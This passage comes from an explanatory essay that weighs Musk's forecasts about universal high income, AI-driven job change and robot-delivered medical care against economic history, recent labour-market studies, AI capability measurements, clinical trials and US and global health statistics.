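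These trials tested something narrower than what Musk forecasts. Even the American payment was only a fifth of the $60,000 in the example, and it was temporary, so few people would have given up a career for it. It also went to too few people to change rents or wages in Texas or Illinois. Most importantly, donors and research funders provided the money, so nobody in the participating communities had to pay the taxes that a permanent national scheme would need.

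The researchers most wanted to know whether people with a free income work less. That would also matter far less in Musk's future, because if robots did the work, people working an hour or two less each week would hardly reduce output. The payment would depend on whether the robots' owners kept paying for it, and a trial can't test that when its funders have promised the money in advance.

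## Would jobs change or disappear?

Musk answered the reporter's question about lost jobs by citing human computers, the people who once did calculations by hand. Machines took over their entire occupation, and people in the wider economy continued to find work.

### The people who calculated by hand

No census seems to have counted human computers as a separate occupation, but the largest groups had hundreds of members. David Grier's *When Computers Were Human* (2005) describes the Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed and grew to about 450 people. Many had little schooling, so the planners broke each calculation into very simple steps, and some groups did nothing but add. Jennifer Light's *When Computers Were Women* (1999) describes how nearly 200 women calculated the paths of artillery shells at the University of Pennsylvania during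 the Second World War.

A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate one path. ENIAC, the electronic computer the university built for the army, needed 30 seconds. Six of the women became its first programmers. At the Langley aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, human computers kept working until the late 1950s. Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of Black women there, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to her colleagues.

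Human computing largely disappeared as a job within about 15 years of ENIAC, and some human computers moved on to better jobs with the new machines. Historians know much less about what happened to the rest. There were also so few human computers that almost any growing economy could have absorbed them.

Banks employed far more people to calculate, mostly with machines. Clerks had used adding machines since the 1890s and bookkeeping machines since the 1920s. By the early 1950s Bank of America was opening about 23,000 new checking accounts a month, and its branches closed at 2 pm so clerks could finish the day's records. From 1959 a computer system called ERMA took over the bookkeeping. Cheaper record-keeping helped banks serve more customers in more branches, and American banks employed roughly twice as many people in 1980 as in 1960.

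These totals don't show what happened to individual clerks, but there is better evidence for telephone operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, uses census records from the decades when American cities switched to mechanical exchanges. Connecting calls had been one of the most common jobs for young women, and after a switch the number of young operators in a city fell by 50% to 80%. Young women who came of age afterwards were still as likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But existing operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

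Musk's "evolution of roles" is a fair description of what happened to the younger women. It leaves out the operators.

### Bookkeepers after the spreadsheet

Before the first popular spreadsheet program, VisiCalc, went on sale in 1979, an accountant who changed one figure in a budget had to recalculate every total that depended on it. VisiCalc did this in seconds. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but about 600,000 more accountants. Once accountants could quickly and cheaply calculate what would happen if sales fell by 5%, clients asked such questions far more often and needed someone to interpret the answers.

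The two occupations together grew by less than a tenth while total American employment grew by about half. Most of the new jobs were therefore in other fields, though people often cite this case as one in which technology created more jobs than it destroyed. A clerk also couldn't simply become an accountant, because that usually takes a degree.

### The argument from history

Musk's answer depends on an argument that goes roughly like this:

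1. Machines have taken over many kinds of work in the past.
2. New kinds of work appeared each time, and eventually nearly everyone who wanted a job could find one.
3. The new work went to people because they could do it better or more cheaply than machines.
4. People will also be better or cheaper than machines at the new work that appears after AI.

Therefore jobs will change, but there will be enough of them.

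The historical premises are strong. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Adjustment can take a long time, as it did for the telephone operators, but mass unemployment has never become permanent.

The premise about the future is much weaker, because a long record of finding new uses for a worker can end when a machine becomes general enough. This happened to horses. Someone could have made the same argument about them in 1900, when railways had taken over long journeys but cities needed more horses than ever to carry people and goods to and from the stations. Then engines became good enough for short trips and farm work too, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The comparison doesn't prove that people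 will lose their work too, since they can learn far more jobs than horses can, and they can vote.

### When the machine can learn the new job

Spreadsheets made financial analysis more valuable, but people still had to decide what to analyse and explain the results to a board of directors. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which automation keeps taking over old tasks while new ones keep appearing. In the model, workers do well if new tasks appear fast enough and people are initially better at them than machines.

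AI that can learn a wide range of tasks might be better than people at new tasks from the start. Suppose firms need somebody to check the accounts that AI agents prepare. With an older technology, this would have become a new occupation, but a firm today might try a second AI agent first. If that agent learns to do the job well, the developer can run thousands of copies of it the same day, while each new human checker needs months of training.

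There are several reasons why employers might still want people.

Some jobs may last because people prefer to have a person do them. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for more than 20 years, yet fans still follow human players. If machines made most goods very cheap, people would have more money left for things like live music or a good waiter, and wages for such work could even rise. But only a few chess players make a living from the game, so the number of these jobs would depend largely on how many ordinary services people would pay extra to get from a person.

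**Trust and law.** A client may want an adviser who has a reputation to lose. The law also reserves some work for people, such as judging a criminal trial. This legal protection can last as long as voters want it, though firms will press for exceptions if machines become clearly better.

**Comparative advantage** is the economic principle that leaving a task to someone who is worse at it can be worthwhile if the better worker has something more valuable to do. For example, an hour on an AI chip might produce either $200 worth of research or five sets of accounts, while a person can do one set of accounts an hour and no research. Each set of accounts done on the chip would cost $40 in lost research, so a firm would rather pay a person up to $40 an hour. If companies then build so many chips that research from an extra hour of chip time is worth only $5, the person can charge no more than $1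 an hour.

Comparative advantage gives people work as long as chips are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Customers' preference for human workers and laws that require them protect workers better, because adding chips doesn't weaken either.

### The jobs that nobody filled

The strongest recent evidence of trouble is about hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a report on white-collar work. RAISE US, a nonprofit backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies, helps workers retrain for an economy with AI, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

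In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with actual employment. They report that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the "missing workers aren't being laid off" and that employers had never hired them.

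The shortfall is about 4.5%, assuming the earlier growth would have continued. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. By then the Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate from almost zero to nearly 5%.

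Another of their findings is harder to explain without AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But these industries may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they over-hired in 2021.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, which handles pay for American employers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The comparison accounts for anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales, and the pattern remained when they left out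 technology firms. The study cannot rule out other causes that affected junior staff in particular occupations.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports a similar pattern by college subject. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

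This is almost the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. Experienced staff have mostly kept their jobs, while newcomers are having trouble. That may also cause problems later, because people become senior accountants by first being junior ones. The unemployment figure Musk cited can leave out much of this. It includes only people who have no job and are looking for one, so a graduate who works in a café or returns to university isn't included.

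### Studies that find little effect

Other researchers have found almost no effect on workers in general. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant change in either, even though many of the workers used chatbots. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's launch than in the early years of the internet.

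Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, also found no detectable effect on employment. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to split 321 occupations into two groups by AI use, then compared how the groups changed between 2015 and 2025. But they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the high-use occupations after 2023, and they suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI instead of cutting staff.

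The explanation is doubtful. The effect was largest among the lowest-paid workers and absent among top earners, even though highly paid office workers use AI heavily. Low-paid workers also had unusually fast pay rises after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could produce a similar pattern in the data. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm with its own interest in where the gains go.

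The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked workers how AI had affected their jobs. In his survey of 1,250 Americans, which YouGov carried out in summer 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% figure is uncertain because people don't always know why they lost a job, and because it represents only about 38 people. The survey also can't count jobs that employers never advertised.

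The studies conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 are roughly 8% of the American workforce. If a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall in that group's employment is only about 0.2% of all jobs, which a study of the whole workforce would easily miss. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not yet reduced total employment by much.

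Most of the detailed studies also use data from 2025 or earlier, which predates the most capable AI agents, so the studies are weak evidence of how those agents will affect employment.

Forecasts closer to Musk's answer still involve a lot of disruption. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, published by the consultancy McKinsey on the day of the lunch, expect that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

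### How long a task AI can finish

Changes to jobs appear in employment data only after they have happened. METR, the nonprofit whose staff now evaluate models inside Anthropic, measures what AI can do, which may give earlier warning of those changes.

Its main measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Human time is used here as a measure of difficulty, since AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

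In March 2025 the best model could finish tasks that take a person about an hour, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the doubling continued at that pace, AI could finish tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028.

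The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

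*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's results also don't show that AI can now do a week of anyone's job. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its human testers also knew little about the project beforehand, so an employee who knows the firm would often be faster than they were.

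AI does worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models came close to the required standard, while models from a year earlier had clearly missed it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

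In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. According to Faisal's summary of the results, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam concludes that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. His comparison is a good reason not to convert a time horizon into a number of lost jobs. However, an employer may not need AI to work alone, because one accountant who corrects an AI's mistakes can still do the work of several.

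The argument from history depends mainly on how many kinds of new work AI can learn. METR's results suggest that AI learns very quickly where a computer can check the answers, as in much of programming, and more slowly where success depends on judgment. People therefore have an advantage in new tasks for now, but it is shrinking.

### Can both of Musk's claims hold?

Musk's example of human computers fits poorly with his universal high income. The people who might have done that job found other work, so they didn't need a universal income. If most people do need one in the future, the pattern he relied on, of people moving into other work, will have ended.

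Both claims can be true if jobs change first and work becomes optional later. That sequence is compatible with current evidence of weak hiring for beginners in an economy that still has plenty of jobs.

People would not all reach the second period at the same time. Some would lose their careers while most of their neighbours were still working. A universal income that began only when the majority needed it would come too late for the first people to lose work, and voters with secure jobs might not want to pay for it sooner.

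Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather keep everyone in work. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where needs are going unmet. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. His proposal suits the transition better than a universal high income because it costs less and can start with the people who lose their jobs first. If Musk's dates are right, robots might eventually do much of this work too, but someone who is 50 now could reach retirement before then.

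## Would everyone get better medical care than Musk?

Taken literally, Musk is promising that everyone alive could have better medical care than the richest man in the world gets today. Something like this has happened before. In the summer of 1924, President Calvin Coolidge's 16-year-old son got a blister playing tennis at the White House. He died of blood poisoning a week later because no doctor had a drug that could stop the infection. Antibiotics that cost a few dollars can now stop such an infection, so an ordinary patient with this illness gets better care than a president's son did then.

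Musk would be right about medicine in general only if machines could diagnose illness, choose treatments, perform surgery and nurse patients. Patients would also need access to drugs and equipment. The evidence that machines can do this work is strong for some kinds of diagnosis and much weaker for surgery and nursing.

### Trials in patients

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in The Lancet in January. The researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each X-ray, which is the usual practice. In the other, AI assigned each X-ray to one radiologist or two and helped them spot possible cancers.

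Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest came to light between screening rounds. In both groups, about 1.5% of the women without cancer had a false alarm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, the radiologists with AI also had 44% less reading to do.

It is not yet clear how much healthier the women were as a result. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer that appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those doesn't help anyone.

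AI also helps during colonoscopies by highlighting growths on the doctor's screen. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. But using AI regularly may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. In another study, after doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. The study only compared the periods before and after, so something else may have changed too.

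In all these studies a doctor was still in charge. An eye test for people with diabetes comes closer to what Musk described, because the AI gives a result without a specialist checking it. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease it tests for, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Musk would probably do better with a good eye specialist, but for somebody who can't get to one, the AI test would be far better than no test.

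### Test cases and real conversations

Chatbots do very well on written medical cases. In one trial in Sánchez's review, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can evidently get the answer right without helping the doctors who can consult it.

Choosing a treatment is a separate skill from diagnosing the disease. In a study reported in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and asked what they would do next for each patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. This is encouraging, but the study did not test the doctors' choices on patients.

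Ordinary people have more trouble using chatbots for medical questions than doctors do. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong. When given the full description directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who talked to the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they liked. Many chatbot users left out important details, much as patients do with doctors. Newer models are stronger and probably ask better questions, but higher scores on written cases wouldn't show whether they do.

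The most relevant study for Musk's claim took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) followed 39,849 visits. In about half of them, an AI tool read the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards. OpenAI, which supplied the model, carried out the study with the clinics, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

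### Robot surgeons

Musk's forecasts about robot surgeons have dates, unlike his promise at the White House. The Indian Sun (2025) reports that he made the first on X on 27 April 2025. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts robots will outshine even the best surgeons* quotes him as writing that robots would surpass good surgeons "within a few years" and the best ones "within ~5 years", or by about April 2030.

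In January 2026 he went further, saying on Diamandis's podcast that by 2030 there would probably be more Optimus robots that were great surgeons than there were surgeons on Earth. He also said that everyone would have better care than "what the President receives right now", as Fortune (2026) reported. At the White House, with the president next to him, he also used himself as the example.

Khan's *Are robots going to replace human surgeons soon?* reports that the 2025 post came after news about Hugo, a surgical robot made by Medtronic that had assisted in 137 operations. Hugo is poor evidence for the forecast because a surgeon controls its arms from a console. The same is true of da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, which surgeons used in about 2.7 million operations in 2024.

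Musk's own example was better. His company Neuralink uses a robot to insert threads only slightly wider than a red blood cell into the brain, a job too delicate for human hands, but a human surgeon opens the skull first. Some prostate operations divide the work similarly. A surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and a machine then cuts it away with a water jet. These robots outperform people at one step but can't do the rest of the operation.

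The most impressive work on whole sequences of surgical steps is still in the laboratory. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues describe a robot that learned from videos of surgeons. Without human help, it successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, though more slowly than a surgeon. The organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

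Neither of Musk's forecasts has failed yet. The first could come true for a few routine operations by 2030 if progress is fast. The second is very unlikely. The world had about 1.1 million specialist surgeons in 2015, so Tesla would have to build more than a million surgical robots in about four years, starting from a robot that was not yet doing significant factory work when he spoke.

Safety trials would also take time. If 1% of patients die after a certain operation, a trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the robot had doubled the risk. Researchers would have to run such trials for many kinds of operation, though a robot that proved safe could pass its skill to every copy at once.

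### Drugs and nursing

AI has started to produce new drugs. The best-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and help design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The groups were small, and a larger trial could still fail to show a benefit.

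Robots have made less progress with nursing, which involves washing, lifting, feeding and comforting people who may be confused or in pain. Hospitals use them mostly to carry supplies. Some Japanese nursing homes use them to help lift residents and monitor them in bed. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, found that homes with robots tended to employ more care workers. Such robots may make the work easier, but giving eight billion people better nursing than Musk could buy would require machines that do most of it.

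### The American figures

Stanciuc set four figures about American healthcare against Musk's words. They hold up, though two need some explanation.

The first is health spending of $14,775 per American in 2024, nearly double the average in comparable countries. Other totals for that year are as high as $15,474, the figure in World Health Systems Facts' *US Health Care Spending Rose* (2026), which uses a broader measure that includes investment in research and buildings. The second is a life expectancy 3.7 years below that of comparable countries. *How does U.S. life expectancy compare to other countries?*, by Rakshit, Cotter and McGough, gives the same gap, with 79.0 years against 82.7. The gap was 4.1 years in 2023.

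Stanciuc also writes that 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any time in 2025. Insurance Business' *US uninsured rate holds at 7.9% for 2025* (2026) gives the same number but says they were uninsured "at some point" in the year, which would be a much milder problem. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* counts anyone with insurance for even part of the year as insured, so Stanciuc is right.

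The last figure is the 3 million members lost by the insurance marketplaces, where people without cover from an employer or the government can buy their own. *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that enrolment fell from 22.1 million to 19.2 million after extra subsidies expired at the end of 2025. These totals include everyone in marketplace plans, with or without a subsidy.

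Not all 3 million became uninsured. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* cites a survey in which 9% of 2025 marketplace members said they had no insurance for 2026, which would be about 2 million people. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026), published in December, uses an official survey conducted between February and June to estimate that 29.8 million people were uninsured at the time, up from 28.0 million in 2025, though the rise could be due to chance.

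Counting the uninsured also misses people whose insurance pays for too little. The average deductible in marketplace plans, which patients must pay before most of their coverage starts, rose by more than $1,000 in 2026. Nearly half of adults under 65 had inadequate insurance or none that year (Burns 2026, *Nearly half of US adults under 65 had little to no health insurance*).

### What cheaper machines could change

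These gaps have different causes, and cheaper diagnosis or surgery would help with some much more than others.

| Gap in the United States | Main causes | What cheaper machine care could do |
|---|---|---|
| High spending | Higher prices for treatment | Lower the cost, if competition forces hospitals to pass it on |
| Too few family doctors | Cost of training, limited places, burnout | A lot for routine care, if the law lets machines prescribe |
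| People without insurance | Law, and premiums they can't afford | Provide cheap advice, but not pay for a hospital stay |
| Shorter lives | Overdoses, road deaths, heart disease and others | Help most with long-term illnesses such as heart disease |

The most promising use of AI here is to ease the shortage of family doctors. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the United States has 0.3 primary care doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 1.1 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An AI system is available at any hour and doesn't need ten years of training. The law is beginning to allow AI to do some of a doctor's work. In January 2026 Utah started a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one.

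High spending is harder to fix because Americans pay more for each doctor's visit and hospital stay, even though they see doctors less often and have shorter stays than people in comparable countries. KFF's *International Comparison of Health Systems* puts US spending on hospitals, clinics and doctors at $9,201 per person, compared with $4,254 in those countries. A hospital that saves half its radiologists' time can keep the savings instead of lowering its prices if its patients have nowhere else to go.

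Hospital treatment doesn't explain much of the gap in life expectancy either. In the United States, 4.5% of patients admitted with a stroke caused by a blood clot die within 30 days, versus 6.9% in comparable countries. Americans lose far more years of life than people in those countries to overdoses, road accidents and heart disease. A robot surgeon can operate on crash victims but can't prevent crashes, as safer roads would.

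Insurance coverage depends mainly on political decisions. Recent changes to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, could leave about 10 million more people uninsured over a decade, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates reported by Fortune (2026). The reporter who interrupted Musk had a point, since more than half of Americans get insurance through an employer. A universal high income would help, but at today's prices average health spending would take about a quarter of a $60,000 payment.

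### Care in poor countries

The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in December 2025 that 4.6 billion people, more than half of humanity, lacked full access to essential health services. The shortage is even worse for surgery. A Lancet commission estimated in 2015 that 5 billion people could not get safe, affordable operations when they needed them.

At American prices, the world could not pay for everyone to get better medical care than Musk. Spending $14,775 on each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $121 trillion a year, roughly everything the world produces at market exchange rates, and would buy them the care of an average American rather than Musk's. His prediction could come true only if machines made medicine far cheaper.

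Everyone could fairly soon get better medical advice and diagnosis than Musk does. Malawi has roughly one doctor for every 20,000 people, so a nurse there with a good AI system on her phone might offer her patients advice and diagnoses they have never had access to. But close to a billion people in poorer countries depend on clinics with unreliable electricity or none, and a robot surgeon would also need sterile instruments, blood and anaesthetics.

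Even very cheap medicine doesn't reach everyone. Pneumonia still kills more than 700,000 children under five each year, even though antibiotics have been in general use for about 80 years and a child's course of amoxicillin costs less than a dollar. Many of these children live far from a clinic, or their parents bring them too late, or the clinic has run out of the drug or of oxygen.

Somebody also has to keep paying for care. In early 2025 Musk's cost-cutting team helped dismantle USAID, the American aid agency, which had paid for HIV drugs, malaria treatment and vaccines in many poor countries. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in The Lancet that July that the cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. Their model assumes that the cuts last and nobody else replaces the funding. The medicines already existed and most were cheap, but clinics ran short of them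 because a government had stopped paying.
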